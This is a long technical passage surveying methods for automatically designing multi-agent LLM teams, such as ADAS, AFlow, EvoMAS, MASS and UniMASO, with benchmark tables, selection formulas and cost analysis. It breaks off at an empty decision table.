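In a search over whole designs, each candidate is a complete team with its own agents, prompts, tools and order of work, so the search can change the agents as well as their arrangement. For example, one step can drop the planner, add a second coder and rewrite the tester's prompt.

Software has to be able to run each candidate, so a design needs an exact written form. There are three common ones:

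- Code: a program that calls the model with different prompts and passes the outputs on. The example team would be a short program with a loop that returns failed code to the coder.
- Graph: a point for each agent and a link for each message, as in GPTSwarm.
- Configuration: a structured file that lists each agent's model, prompt, tools and links. A fixed program reads the file and runs the team.

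### The search loop

1. Choose a parent: the software selects one or more earlier designs to build on.
2. Propose: a meta-agent reads the parents and their results, and writes a new design.
3. Run: the new team attempts the validation tasks, a set of tasks with known answers or tests that the search uses to compare designs.
4. Score: the software calculates the success rate, sometimes minus a penalty for cost.
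5. Store: the design and its score go into an archive, and the loop starts again.

At the end, developers test the best design on new tasks. Step 3 uses most of the computation, because every candidate attempts every validation task. A search with 30 designs and 128 tasks needs 3,840 runs, and each run may involve many model calls.

### ADAS: writing new designs from an archive

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes a system in which a meta-agent writes designs in Python. Later papers usually call this system ADAS. A framework of fewer than 100 lines handles the model calls, so the meta-agent only has to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer.

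The archive starts with known designs, such as self-consistency and debate between several models. In each round, the meta-agent reads the whole archive with its scores, describes a new design and writes the code. It then reviews its proposal twice for novelty and mistakes. If the code crashes, the meta-agent has up to five attempts to repair it.

The archive also keeps weak designs, because later designs may reuse parts of them. In a search on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the third round produced a design that writes several answers, refines them and combines the best. The final design added a feedback mechanism based on ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12.

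On four other benchmarks, GPT-4 wrote designs for 30 rounds and GPT-3.5 ran them. DROP scores are F1 and the others are accuracy:

| Design | DROP (reading) | MGSM (mathematics) | MMLU (mixed subjects) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 64.4 | 28.2 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Best hand-written design | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Optimized prompt only | 69.1 | 30.6 | 67.6 | 32.9 |
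| ADAS | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| ADAS, starting with an empty archive | 73.9 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 32.7 |

The gains are large on DROP and MGSM, but on MMLU and GPQA they are about the size of the margin of error, roughly 3 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for these questions, which a better arrangement of calls can't supply. Starting with an empty archive instead of known designs gave a much better result in mathematics, perhaps because the known designs had narrowed the search.

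Some designs also beat hand-written ones on a different benchmark or with a different model. The best design found on MGSM scored 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-written design. A design found on ARC with GPT-3.5 scored 48.3% there with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-written design. The ARC comparison favours the found design, because the researchers chose the ARC designs by their test scores. A search and its evaluation cost about $500 on ARC and about $300 on each of the other benchmarks.

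### AFlow: tree search over code

As an archive of designs grows, the meta-agent has more to read each round. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead arranges designs in a tree, where each point is a complete program of model calls and each branch is one change to it. The meta-agent sees only the history of the program it is editing, including which earlier changes helped or hurt and logs of that program's answers. The method is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore promising moves further while still trying others.

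AFlow also supplies building blocks, called operators. One generates several answers and picks one, another reviews and revises an answer, and others write code or run tests. The search works as follows:

1. The software sets aside 20% of the tasks for validation and runs a blank template on them five times. It keeps the tasks on which the template's score varies most.
2. It picks a parent from the best three programs and the blank template.
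3. The meta-agent makes one change, such as adding an operator or editing a prompt.
4. The new program attempts the validation tasks five times, and the software averages the scores.
5. The software records with the parent whether the change helped.

The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best three programs go five rounds without improving. Dropping tasks with stable scores saves runs, but it also removes tasks that the template always fails but a better design might solve.

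The probability of choosing program i as the parent is:

P(i) = λ × 1/n + (1 − λ) × exp( α × (sᵢ − s_max) ) / sum over j of exp( α × (sⱼ − s_max) )

Here n is the number of programs to choose from, sᵢ is the score of program i and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every program an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. The main text sets λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4. Suppose three programs score 66, 64 and 60, and the blank template scores 50. Their chances of being chosen are then 57%, 28%, 10% and 5%. The paper's appendix swaps the two constants, which would give 40%, 30%, 19% and 11%. If the scores were written as fractions, such as 0.66 instead of 66, all four chances would be close to 25%, and the search would hardly favour good programs.

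AFlow keeps exploring because even the blank template always has at least a λ/n chance of selection. Qi and colleagues describe this selection step as an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus for candidates that the search has rarely tried, but AFlow's formula doesn't count past tries.

With GPT-4o-mini running the programs, the scores on new tasks were:

| Method | HotpotQA | DROP | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH (hardest level) | Average |
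|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 68.1 | 68.3 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 72.8 |
| Self-consistency | 68.9 | 78.8 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| ADAS | 64.5 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 73.5 | 80.6 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |

The paper reports relative gains of 5.7% over hand-written methods and 19.5% over ADAS, which correspond to 4.3 and 13.1 points. The largest gain over self-consistency is on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The winning program on MBPP writes three solutions, picks one, tests it and tries to repair it if it fails. It could use the first test case of each problem, whereas the hand-written methods in the table only prompt the model. Part of the gain therefore comes from being able to test its answers.

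The operators mattered less than expected. Without them, AFlow still reached 93.1% on GSM8K and produced its own way of combining several answers. Its programs transferred between models with mixed results. One found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8% on HumanEval when run with GPT-4o-mini, slightly below self-consistency.

Two later systems build on this kind of search. *A²Flow* (2025) derives the operators from expert examples instead of having people define them, and reports 37% lower resource use than leading rivals. *BayesFlow* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy up to 9 points higher than earlier workflow generators, without training a model.

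### EvoAgent: mutation and crossover of roles

*EvoAgent* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2025) needs only one working agent to start. It treats that agent as the first member of a population and uses a language model to produce varied descendants. Mutation changes an agent's settings, such as its role or prompt. Crossover combines the settings of two agents. A model then checks the quality of the new agents and selects which ones to keep, and these form a team.

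For example, mutating the coder could produce one agent that looks for unusual inputs and another that plans before it writes code. Crossover could then combine them into an agent that plans for unusual inputs. Because a language model makes these changes, the resulting agents are more likely to be coherent than if the software mixed sentences from two prompts at random.

EvoAgent evolves the agents in a team rather than the links between them. Qi and colleagues classify it as a system-level method and describe its teams as temporary.

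In *EvoMAS*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested EvoAgent for comparison with their own system. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EvoAgent raised accuracy on the reasoning benchmark BBEH from 33.2% for a single agent to 48.2%. It gained only 1.7 points on the office tasks in WorkBench. On software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, it gained 2.5 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost 3.1 with Qwen3-Coder 480B. More specialists seem to help with some kinds of reasoning, but they are not a general improvement.

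### Keeping the best design of each kind

A search that always builds on its highest-scoring designs can end up with mostly near copies of one design. Quality-diversity search prevents this by dividing designs into kinds and keeping the best of each, so a new design competes only with the current best of its own kind.

Suppose the search sorts designs into kinds by the number of agents and whether they run tests. The archive contains the example team, which solves 60 tasks, and the coder alone, which solves 40 without running tests. The search then finds a single agent that runs its own tests and solves 52. This agent enters the archive because it is the first of its kind. A new team of three agents, including a tester, solves 58 but does not enter, because the existing team of that kind solves 60. The single agent may later be a better starting point for fast, cheap designs.

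Whoever sets up the search has to decide which differences between designs matter. AgentBreeder, a system that scores designs on safety as well as ability, groups them by lists of numbers that represent their behaviour. This can separate designs with the same number of agents, but the groups are harder to interpret than groups based on the number of agents.

### Whether the meta-agent learns from earlier designs

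El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether an archive helps. They used the same four benchmarks and kinds of model as ADAS, and ran three searches of 30 rounds under each condition. The meta-agent read one of three sets of designs:

- Everything: seven starter designs and all later ones, as in ADAS.
- Starters only: the seven starter designs, with nothing from earlier rounds.
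- Best seven: the seven highest-scoring designs so far.

The table shows the average over the four benchmarks for the design with the best validation score:

| What the meta-agent read | Validation | New tasks | New tasks, MGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, best starter design | – | 49.0 | 38.4 |
| Everything | 55.0 | 52.2 | 41.2 |
| Starters only | 60.0 | 55.9 | 51.8 |
| Best seven | 60.3 | 55.2 | 53.5 |

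Reading every earlier design gave worse results than reading none of them, and it made each round more expensive than the last because the prompt kept growing. Choosing the best seven as parents clearly beat reading everything, but compared with using the starters alone, it was only slightly better on the validation tasks and slightly worse on new ones. Its advantage was clearer in the average validation score of the best 15 designs, which was 53.1 with parent selection and 51.2 with the starters only.

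The designs also tended to succeed on the same questions, especially under parent selection. This limits the benefit of keeping several designs and choosing between them for each question. For about 94% to 96% of the questions, at least one of the 90 designs in each condition was correct, but two of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so 90 attempts would include many lucky guesses. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that evolutionary methods produce the most varied agents. This is compatible with the overlap under parent selection, because selecting parents by score alone narrows a population, while quality-diversity search preserves variety.

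### When a search pays for itself

El and colleagues also compared the cost per correct answer. A search has a fixed cost C₀, and the new design then costs c_new per task. If a_new and a_old are the success rates of the new and old designs, the new design breaks even after this many tasks:

n = C₀ / ( c_old × a_new / a_old − c_new )

Suppose a search costs $300 and raises the team's success rate from 60% to 66%, and both designs cost $0.10 per task. The search then pays off after 30,000 tasks. If the new design costs $0.11 or more per task, the search never pays off, because the cost per task has risen by at least the same proportion as the success rate.

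In the experiments, designs from the search usually cost more to run than the starting designs. A search broke even only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions, and only when the meta-agent read just the starting designs. On MGSM and GPQA, no amount of use justified the cost.

This calculation suits tasks where a verifier can reject wrong answers and retrying is cheap. If a wrong answer reaches a customer, avoiding it may be worth far more than the model calls cost, and a search could recover its cost much sooner. Prices also change, and all the designs ran on GPT-3.5, so 15,000 is not a general threshold.

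### ABSTRAL: storing design knowledge in a document

A meta-agent can also learn from a summary of lessons from earlier designs. *ABSTRAL* (Song, Yue and Pang, 2026) keeps this knowledge in a text document that people can read and edit. The document's four parts cover facts about the tasks, rules for choosing a communication graph, descriptions of useful roles, and instructions for building a team that runs.

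In each round, a meta-agent builds a team from the document, runs it, and compares failed runs with successful ones. The type of failure determines which part of the document it changes. If an agent draws the wrong conclusion from correct information, the meta-agent adds a fact. If there is a bottleneck, it adds a rule about the graph, and if one agent has two incompatible jobs, it writes a new specialist role. Every five rounds, it merges repeated rules and deletes those with little support, which keeps the document from growing like the ADAS archive.

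After up to eight rounds, the search starts again with a different kind of team. The new graph must differ from the earlier ones by at least three edits, such as adding an agent or removing a link. The roles must also differ in meaning, so renaming the tester "checker" would not count as a new design. The next search keeps the facts but not the role descriptions.

Song and colleagues tested ABSTRAL on 134 simulated bank tasks with GPT-4o as the agents' model. The first search produced a manager with four specialists, which completed 55% of validation tasks. The next two produced teams that work in parallel, which completed 60% and 70%. They attribute the improvement to the change of graph, but the later searches also inherited facts from the earlier ones, so the experiment does not separate the two causes.

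ABSTRAL's best team completed 66% of 94 new tasks. A single GPT-4o agent completed 50% of the validation tasks in the same software, and 59% of all 134 tasks in an earlier study with simpler software. A second run of ABSTRAL peaked at 65% in validation, compared with 70% in the first run. The teams spent much of their effort on coordination, and only about a quarter of their turns used a tool. They reached the limit of 20 turns on 66% of tasks.

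Song and colleagues report that the search cost about $5 and used 154,000 tokens. That token count covers only the agents, and it would allow only about 320 tokens per run if each of the 24 rounds used a full batch of 20 tasks, so a builder will probably pay more. They also write that the document helps in new domains, but they describe evidence only from new searches on the same bank tasks.

### EvoMAS: evolving configurations

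EvoMAS searches for a design each time a task arrives and keeps what it finds for later tasks. It writes configurations instead of code because a missing bracket or a wrong variable name can stop a generated program from running. On BBEH, 98.9% of its teams ran successfully, compared with 71.5% of those from MAS-GPT, which writes teams as code.

For each task, a meta-agent picks a few relevant designs from a pool and adapts them. It then improves them over several steps through mutation and crossover. Mutation changes one type of component, such as the prompts, the models or the links. Crossover takes the whole communication graph from one parent and combines the prompts, models and tools of both. For instance, a child could have the example team's graph and a more careful tester from another team. A judge model scores each result, with a penalty for tokens and time, and the best design joins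 the pool. The meta-agent also receives summaries of up to three similar past searches.

The percentages of tasks solved were:

| System | BBEH | WorkBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.2 | 40.1 | 33.6 |
| ADAS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7 | 39.2 | 29.9 |
| EvoAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.2 | 41.8 | 36.1 |
| EvoMAS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.5 | 44.5 | 42.7 |
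| Single agent, best of three models | 37.8 | 40.1 | 56.4 |
| EvoMAS, free to mix the three models | 58.7 | 48.9 | 63.8 |

The paper's headline result, a 10.5-point lead for EvoMAS over EvoAgent on BBEH, compares EvoMAS using a mixture of models with EvoAgent using a single model. When both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EvoAgent was 3.7 points ahead. Mixing models did not always help. On SWE-bench Lite, a related set of software repair tasks, EvoMAS solved 52.9% with the mixture and 57.6% with Qwen3-Coder 480B alone.

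EvoMAS's gain doesn't come only from using more tokens. Hu and colleagues also tested other methods on SWE-bench Verified with a similar number of tokens. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single agent that kept trying until it had used 29 million tokens still solved 33.6% of the tasks. Choosing the best of ten attempts used 40 million tokens and solved 37.8%, while EvoMAS used 29 million and solved 42.7%. With the stronger Claude 4.5 Sonnet, EvoMAS solved 79.1%, compared with 71.4% for repeated attempts using the same number of tokens.

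EvoMAS and ABSTRAL address some of the objections raised in the cost study. Both give the meta-agent selected or condensed experience instead of a full archive, and ABSTRAL also forces its designs to differ. On BBEH-Mini, a smaller version of BBEH, EvoMAS scored 40.4% when it carried nothing over between tasks and up to 49.1% when it carried over designs and summaries, so experience from earlier tasks can help.

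EvoMAS still takes a lot of compute. On SWE-bench Verified, it used nearly 13 times as many tokens as one attempt by a single agent, or about ten times as many per solved task. Hu and colleagues expect token use to fall after 300 to 400 tasks, when the pool stabilizes and the system can pick a design and run it once.

### A separate design for each question

Qi and colleagues describe four other systems that also tailor the team to the question. MAS-ZERO does the compute-heavy work while answering. Its meta-agent designs a team, criticizes the design and revises it, and can fall back on something simpler if a team is unnecessary. The meta-agent has no known answer to check its criticism against, so a wrong criticism can lead to a worse team.

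FlowReasoner uses reinforcement learning to train a meta-agent in advance, and the meta-agent then writes a program for each question. MAS-GPT trains a similar model by imitation.

MaAS trains a controller that samples a team from a learned probability distribution over many architectures, called an agentic supernet. For an easy programming task, the controller might choose the coder alone with probability 0.7, the coder and tester with 0.2, and all three agents with 0.1. If these teams need 1, 3 and 5 model calls, the average is 1.8. For a hard task, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for an average of 4 calls. A fixed team of three would use 5 calls on both tasks. Qi and colleagues report that MaAS outperformed earlier methods with 15% of their computation. This lowers the running cost in the break-even formula, but a builder still has to recover the cost of training.

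### Choices for a builder

Searching an unrestricted design space can produce surprising solutions, but it wastes more runs on designs that fail. ADAS can express any design that can be written in Python, including those with loops and conditions. EvoMAS accepts only graphs without loops, so it could not directly represent the link that returns failed code from the example team's tester to its coder. The starting designs also matter, since EvoMAS scored 47.6% on BBEH-Mini when it started from published designs but 33.5% after the same number of steps when it started from an empty pool. A sensible default is to start from a few working teams and allow free code only if the task needs something the restricted form can't express.

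The validation set has to be large enough to distinguish the candidates. If a design solves a share p of tasks in general, its score on n random tasks has a standard error of:

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

At a 60% success rate, the standard error is 11 points with 20 tasks, 4.3 with 128 and 1.5 with 1,000. A design that scores 64% on 128 tasks may be no better than one that scores 60%. Running both on the same tasks removes some of the noise, and repeated runs reduce the part that comes from the model's randomness. Neither helps if the tasks are unrepresentative. The highest of 30 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the winning design is. Screening every design on a small set and running only the leaders on a larger one takes less compute than running them all on the larger set.

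More rounds do not always improve results. EvoMAS scored 49.1% on BBEH-Mini after three steps per task and 47.6% after five. AFlow stops when its leading designs no longer improve, a simple rule that saves runs. ABSTRAL also checks for a plateau, but all three of its searches continued to the limit of eight rounds, so a builder needs a fixed budget as well. The builder can set that budget with the break-even formula. If the team will handle only 2,000 tasks, for example, even a large improvement may not repay a $300 search.

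## Choosing and combining mechanisms across levels

A builder who has set a budget still has to choose which mechanism to use, at which level, and in what order if there are several. Qi and colleagues offer a broad comparison, because they assign each of their 31 systems one or more of the six mechanisms. Their assignments, arranged by level, are:

| Mechanism | Agent level | System level | Meta level |
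|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | MorphAgent, COPPER, AgentCourt, Richelieu, NegotiationGym | AutoAgents, DRTAG&IAAG, MASS, G-Memory, LIET | ADAS, MAS-ZERO |
| Reinforcement learning | COPPER, CoMAS, Multi-Agent Evolve, AdvEvo-MARL, Optima, ECL, Towards AGI | G-Designer, Puppeteer | GPTSwarm, FlowReasoner, MaAS |
| Evolutionary search | Towards AGI | EvoAgent | AgentBreeder, AFlow |
| Fine-tuning | Optima, Towards AGI | – | MAS-GPT |
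| Textual feedback | – | EvoMAC, Agentic Neural Network | – |
| Fixed rules | – | AgentNet, SelfOrg | – |

NegotiationGym rewrites agents' prompts based on the results of past negotiations. In AutoAgents, a planner and several observers draft a team before work begins, while DRTAG&IAAG recruits new agents during a conversation. AdvEvo-MARL trains attacking and defending agents against each other, and ECL trains agents to tell trustworthy colleagues from misleading ones. Towards AGI, a system for agents in physical or simulated surroundings, writes new software tools first and trains weights only if the tools are not enough.

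The table has 35 entries, because COPPER and Optima use two mechanisms each and Towards AGI uses three. Qi and colleagues give the total as 36. Their discussion also doesn't match their lists elsewhere. They call evolutionary search at the system level a gap, although they list EvoAgent there. They describe reinforcement learning as scarce at the meta level, although three of the eight systems there use it, more than use any other mechanism.

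### What the empty cells mean

Five of the 18 cells are empty. The small sample is one reason. Textual feedback and fixed rules have only two systems each, and two systems picked at random from the 31 would be at the same level about 32% of the time. The labels are another reason, since examples for all five cells exist under other names or outside the survey:

- Textual feedback, agent level: the prompt optimizer by Pryzant and colleagues criticizes and rewrites the prompt of a single model.
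- Textual feedback, meta level: AFlow's meta-agent reads logs that set wrong answers beside the right ones. *Multi-Agent Design* credits part of AFlow's success to this and calls it an implicit textual gradient, but Qi and colleagues list AFlow only under evolutionary search.
- Fixed rules, agent level: the smart-home version of Reflexion drops an agent's oldest lesson when a fourth arrives.
- Fixed rules, meta level: MASS, a method that searches over prompts and team designs, uses a formula to decide which building blocks the search may include.
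- Fine-tuning, system level: Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model that then delegated work to helpers in 87 of 110 runs without being told to. Before training, it did so in 1 of 110.

The real limits come from what each mechanism needs to vary, score and store:

| Mechanism | What it varies | What it needs as a score | What it stores | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Any text or code | Optional, but a verifier makes it more reliable | Prompts, memories or code | The model's own ability |
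| Textual feedback | Text written by a known chain of contributors | A written assessment | Prompts or a team description | Detail fades in long chains |
| Fixed rules | A number attached to an existing agent, link or lesson | Success or similarity | The number | Cannot create a new option |
| Fine-tuning | Almost nothing, since it copies examples | A filter for good runs | Weights | Needs examples of success |
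| Reinforcement learning | Choices with known probabilities | A number for each run | Weights or link probabilities | Learns nothing when all runs score the same |
| Evolutionary search | Anything with an exact written form | A number for each candidate | A pool of candidates | Many runs per candidate |

Scoring takes more computation at higher levels. The loop can score one program by running the hidden tests once, but it needs at least one complete run of the team to score a link from the tester to the planner, and 128 runs to score a design on 128 tasks. This affects reinforcement learning and evolutionary search most, because both depend on many scores.

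Reinforcement learning needs access to the weights it trains, but these do not have to be the agents' weights. Puppeteer trains a controller and GPTSwarm trains link probabilities, so the agents in both systems can run on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

Qi and colleagues say the main barrier for textual feedback is the lack of lasting memory. EvoMAC has this problem, but the Agentic Neural Network does not because it keeps its trained teams.

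### Two other classifications

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* covers what changes in an agent, when, how and where. The change can be to the model, its context (prompt and memory), its tools or the architecture, and it can happen during a task or between tasks. It can come from learning from rewards, imitation, or selection within a population, and it can be for general use or for a field such as medicine.

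Under the survey's definition, a change must come from experience, last, and involve some exploration by the system itself. The requirement that a change last would exclude the teams that EvoAgent and EvoMAC assemble for one task. However, the survey does not apply its definition strictly, and also covers early forms that it calls proto-evolution.

It also sets a different goal from the inequality in Qi and colleagues' survey. It looks for the improvement procedure f that maximizes the total score over a sequence of tasks:

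maximize over f: sum from j = 0 to n of U( Π_j, T_j )

Here Π_j is the system at task T_j, and U is its score on that task. Suppose an online team tries a prompt that makes it worse, fails five extra tasks and then restores the old version. The team ends up as good as before, but the five failures still lower the sum. This goal suits a team that learns while it serves users. If the team learns before release, comparing versions is a better fit.

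*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with four parts: the inputs, the agent system, the environment and the optimizer. For the example team, these are the programming tasks, the three agents, the machine that runs the tests, and whatever software changes the team. Treating the optimizer as a separate part helps a builder ask whether the optimizer itself ever improves. Fang and colleagues also give three rules for any change, in order of priority: it must keep the system safe and stable, preserve or improve performance, and make the system more autonomous in adapting itself.

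The three surveys would classify changes to the example team as follows:

| Change | Qi and colleagues | *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line in the tester's prompt | Agent level, prompt | Context | Single agent, prompt |
| New link from tester to planner | System level, links | Architecture | Multi-agent, links |
| New tool for the coder | No clear place | Tools | Single agent, tools |
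| Comparison of whole teams | Meta level | Architecture | Multi-agent, workflow |

Qi and colleagues divide an agent into its prompt, memory and weights, which leaves out tools. This is a serious omission for builders, because new abilities for the web agent let DoVer's corrections solve three more tasks. The other two surveys don't separate the system level from the meta level, so they avoid the awkward boundary between G-Designer and GPTSwarm. None of the three classifications shows which mechanism works best, but each can help builders find options they hadn't considered.

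### MASS: prompts, then links, then prompts again

The strengths of the mechanisms seem to complement each other, yet only three of the 31 systems combine them by Qi and colleagues' labels. *Multi-Agent Design* presents a combination that crosses levels. Its method, Multi-Agent System Search (MASS), has three stages:

1. A prompt optimizer improves a single agent's instructions and adds up to three worked examples from the agent's own correct answers. It then does the same for the smallest version of each building block, such as a debate, a reviewer or a tool that runs code.
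2. The software samples ten team designs from the blocks that helped, and runs each design three times on the validation tasks.
3. The prompt optimizer revises all the prompts in the best design together.

The second stage gives each block an influence I, which is the block's score divided by the single agent's score. A block's chance of being available to a sampled design is:

p = exp( I / 0.05 ) / sum over all blocks of exp( I / 0.05 )

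Suppose debate raises the score by 3%, a reviewer leaves it unchanged and a summarizer lowers it by 3%. The search then has a 54% chance of choosing debate, a 30% chance of choosing the reviewer and a 16% chance of choosing the summarizer. It therefore uses most of its runs on promising blocks without ruling out the others.

The averages over eight sets of reading, mathematics and programming tasks were:

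| Method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 65.3 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency | 68.2 | 63.5 |
| Debate | 70.3 | 65.9 |
| ADAS | 69.7 | 64.8 |
| MASS | 78.8 | 74.3 |

The self-consistency and debate baselines used default prompts, so they are weak comparisons for a method that optimizes prompts. A single agent with an optimized prompt is a better baseline. With the Pro model, the best building block beat that baseline by about 6 points, the search over designs added 3 points, and the last round of prompt edits added 2. On programming tasks, MASS could also add an agent that runs code, which plain debate does not have.

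The order of the stages matters because a good block can look bad when its prompts are bad. On HotpotQA, the search did worse when the researchers skipped the first stage or let it use every block equally. The block that works best alone may not belong in the best team. On MATH, debate was the best single block, but a larger group of agents answering in parallel did best in the second stage.

### MetaAgent-X: training the designer and the agents

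MAS-GPT trains a model to design teams but leaves the agents in those teams unchanged. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) describes a system that trains both the designer and the agents. The same model, Qwen3 8B in the main experiments, fills both roles. As the designer, it writes a short program that sets up a team, and as the executor, it plays all the agents in that team. Training starts with fine-tuning on about 11,000 examples from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 and continues with reinforcement learning.

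For each question, the designer designs four teams and the executor runs each team four times. A design's reward is the average over its four runs, and GRPO compares that reward with those of the other three designs. For the executor, GRPO compares all 16 runs across designs, so an agent that does good work in a badly designed team can receive a negative advantage. MoRSE also trains both a choice and the work that follows it, but avoids this problem by comparing outputs only within the same route.

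Training alternates between the two roles, with 30 steps for the executor and then 30 for the designer. The table shows the averages over three mathematics and three programming benchmarks:

| Training after the fine-tuned start | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 37.3 |
| Alternating | 32.0 | 44.8 |
| Executor only | 30.7 | 39.6 |
| Designer only | 27.5 | 38.6 |
| Both roles at once | 25.2 | 36.7 |

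Training both roles at once made the model worse, and it eventually repeated meaningless text until it reached the length limit. Training only the designer, as earlier systems did, helped very little. After training alternated between the two roles, the designer assigned about 70% of the AIME problems to a solver and a critic, but 55% of the easier APPS programming problems to a single agent.

Across the six benchmarks, the trained system averaged 38.3, compared with 32.2 after fine-tuning alone and 29.1 for a single agent trained with GRPO. The single agent did not learn from DeepSeek-V3.2, so part of the system's lead over the single agent comes from the larger model's examples. The headline gain of 21.7 points is on AIME24, where an untrained single agent scored 18.3% and the trained system scored 40.0%. MaAS, which trains only its controller, scored 45.8% on the same test.

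Designing a team for each question may not be better than training one good team. *MetaAgent-X* reports an average score of 39.8 for teams designed per question, over the four benchmarks it shares with the AT-GRPO paper. AT-GRPO's fixed teams averaged 41.2 on those benchmarks. The results should be roughly comparable, because both papers trained from the same base model and report the same single-agent scores.

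### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision: alternating search and fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues also call their method MASS, which in their case stands for Multi-Agent Self-Supervision. One model, Qwen3.6 27B, does the work, judges it and improves the team. Each cycle has two parts:

1. Search: the model writes a plan for a team, with each helper's role, instructions and required report, and the order in which an orchestrator calls the helpers. It runs the plan, compares the result with the best so far, keeps the winner and writes another plan. This is evolutionary search with a population of one.
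2. Fine-tuning: the model runs each task's best plan 18 times and ranks the results in a tournament. It trains on the top 15 runs, after the software has deleted the plan from the orchestrator's prompt.

After two cycles on eight research tasks, outside judges preferred the new model's work to the original's in 69.9% of comparisons on three new tasks. The results on public benchmarks were mixed:

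| Benchmark | Original | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programs, %) | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| MLR-Bench (machine learning papers, out of 10) | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (research projects, share of checklist) | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (data modelling, baseline 0, best human 1) | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks, %) | 37.5 | 35.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs, %) | 62.6 | 61.1 |

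The main result is a score per output token 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on the first four benchmarks. This measure also rises when the model writes less. On DSBench the score rose by only 2%, so the model must have used at least 15% fewer tokens for score per token to be at least 1.2 times as high. The two software benchmarks show small losses, about as large as the variation between trials.

The gain on MLR-Bench is statistically significant if the five repeated trials of each task count as separate observations (p = 0.005), but not if each of the 12 tasks counts as one observation (p = 0.23). The second test is more relevant to new tasks, and Lee and colleagues conclude that they have not established a consistent gain across research tasks. The overall average rose because the new model delivered more papers, 50 of 60 compared with the original model's 31, though the average score of a delivered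 paper fell from 3.07 to 2.88.

None of the 180 runs on MLR-Bench used a helper, so better teamwork cannot explain that gain. On the researchers' own tasks, the model learned to form teams, but a prompt can produce much of the same effect. After one cycle, the new model won 62.4% of comparisons when neither model received advice about teams, but only 53.5% when both received the same general instruction to organize a team. A builder should try such an instruction before training the model, since the first cycle's training took 19 hours on six H100 processors, not counting the search.

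There is better evidence that the model improved at designing teams. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out plans from both versions, and the first-cycle model's plans won 64% of the comparisons. Since the same model carried out all the plans, the difference must come from the plans themselves. But the first-cycle model had also used its own stronger judge during the search, so better planning may not account for all of the gain.

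### UniMASO: choosing a prompt and a model for each agent

All three agents in the example team use the same model, but a simple job may not need an expensive one. Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, introduce UniMASO, which chooses a prompt and one of five models for each agent. A judge compares each candidate with the present version in three ways: how well the agent does its job, how its output affects the next agents, and how it affects the final answer. The weighted average of these comparisons is U, where 0.5 means no preference. The search continues with a candidate if:

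U × η^(−0.2) > 0.5

η (eta) is the candidate's cost divided by the present cost. A change that the judge prefers 55% of the time but that doubles the cost scores 0.48, so the search drops it. One that the judge prefers only 47% of the time but that halves the cost scores 0.54 and stays. After this local search, the agents' separate choices go through a joint step that checks how they fit together, and a memory of past successes and failures guides the next round.

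These are the averages over five benchmarks, with running costs in millions of tokens weighted by price:

| System | Score | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, optimized prompt | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Team of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents, default prompts | 68.2 | 184.6 |
| Team of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents, optimized prompts | 69.8 | 208.3 |
| UniMASO, prompts first and then models | 66.4 | 64.2 |
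| UniMASO, prompts and models together | 70.4 | 30.9 |

UniMASO's headline saving of 85% is relative to a team in which every agent uses the most expensive model. A single agent using that model with a good prompt costs about as much to run as UniMASO's mixed team and scores 2.1 points lower. UniMASO's lead over the expensive team comes almost entirely from one set of mathematics problems, where UniMASO scored 82.4 and the expensive team scored 78.1.

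The search used some of the evaluation questions, but not their answers. This probably had little effect, since a configuration tuned on a different mathematics set still scored 81.3. Raising the exponent from 0.2 to 1 penalizes cost more heavily, yet it produced a team that cost 51% more to run. The search is evidently noisy, and the choice of published settings may have been partly lucky.

UniMASO's results seem to be evidence against working in stages, but MASS and MetaAgent-X report good results from it. The difference may be that the staged version of UniMASO chose prompts for one model, then switched to another model without ever revising the prompts. MASS edits the prompts again after choosing the links, and MetaAgent-X returns to each role repeatedly. A builder can therefore change one part at a time, as long as the loop later returns to the parts it changed first.

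### A decision table

These starting points follow from the evidence on the individual mechanisms. The budgets are rough. A run is one attempt by the whole team at one task.

| Access to weights | Verifier | Budget in runs | Must the change last? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
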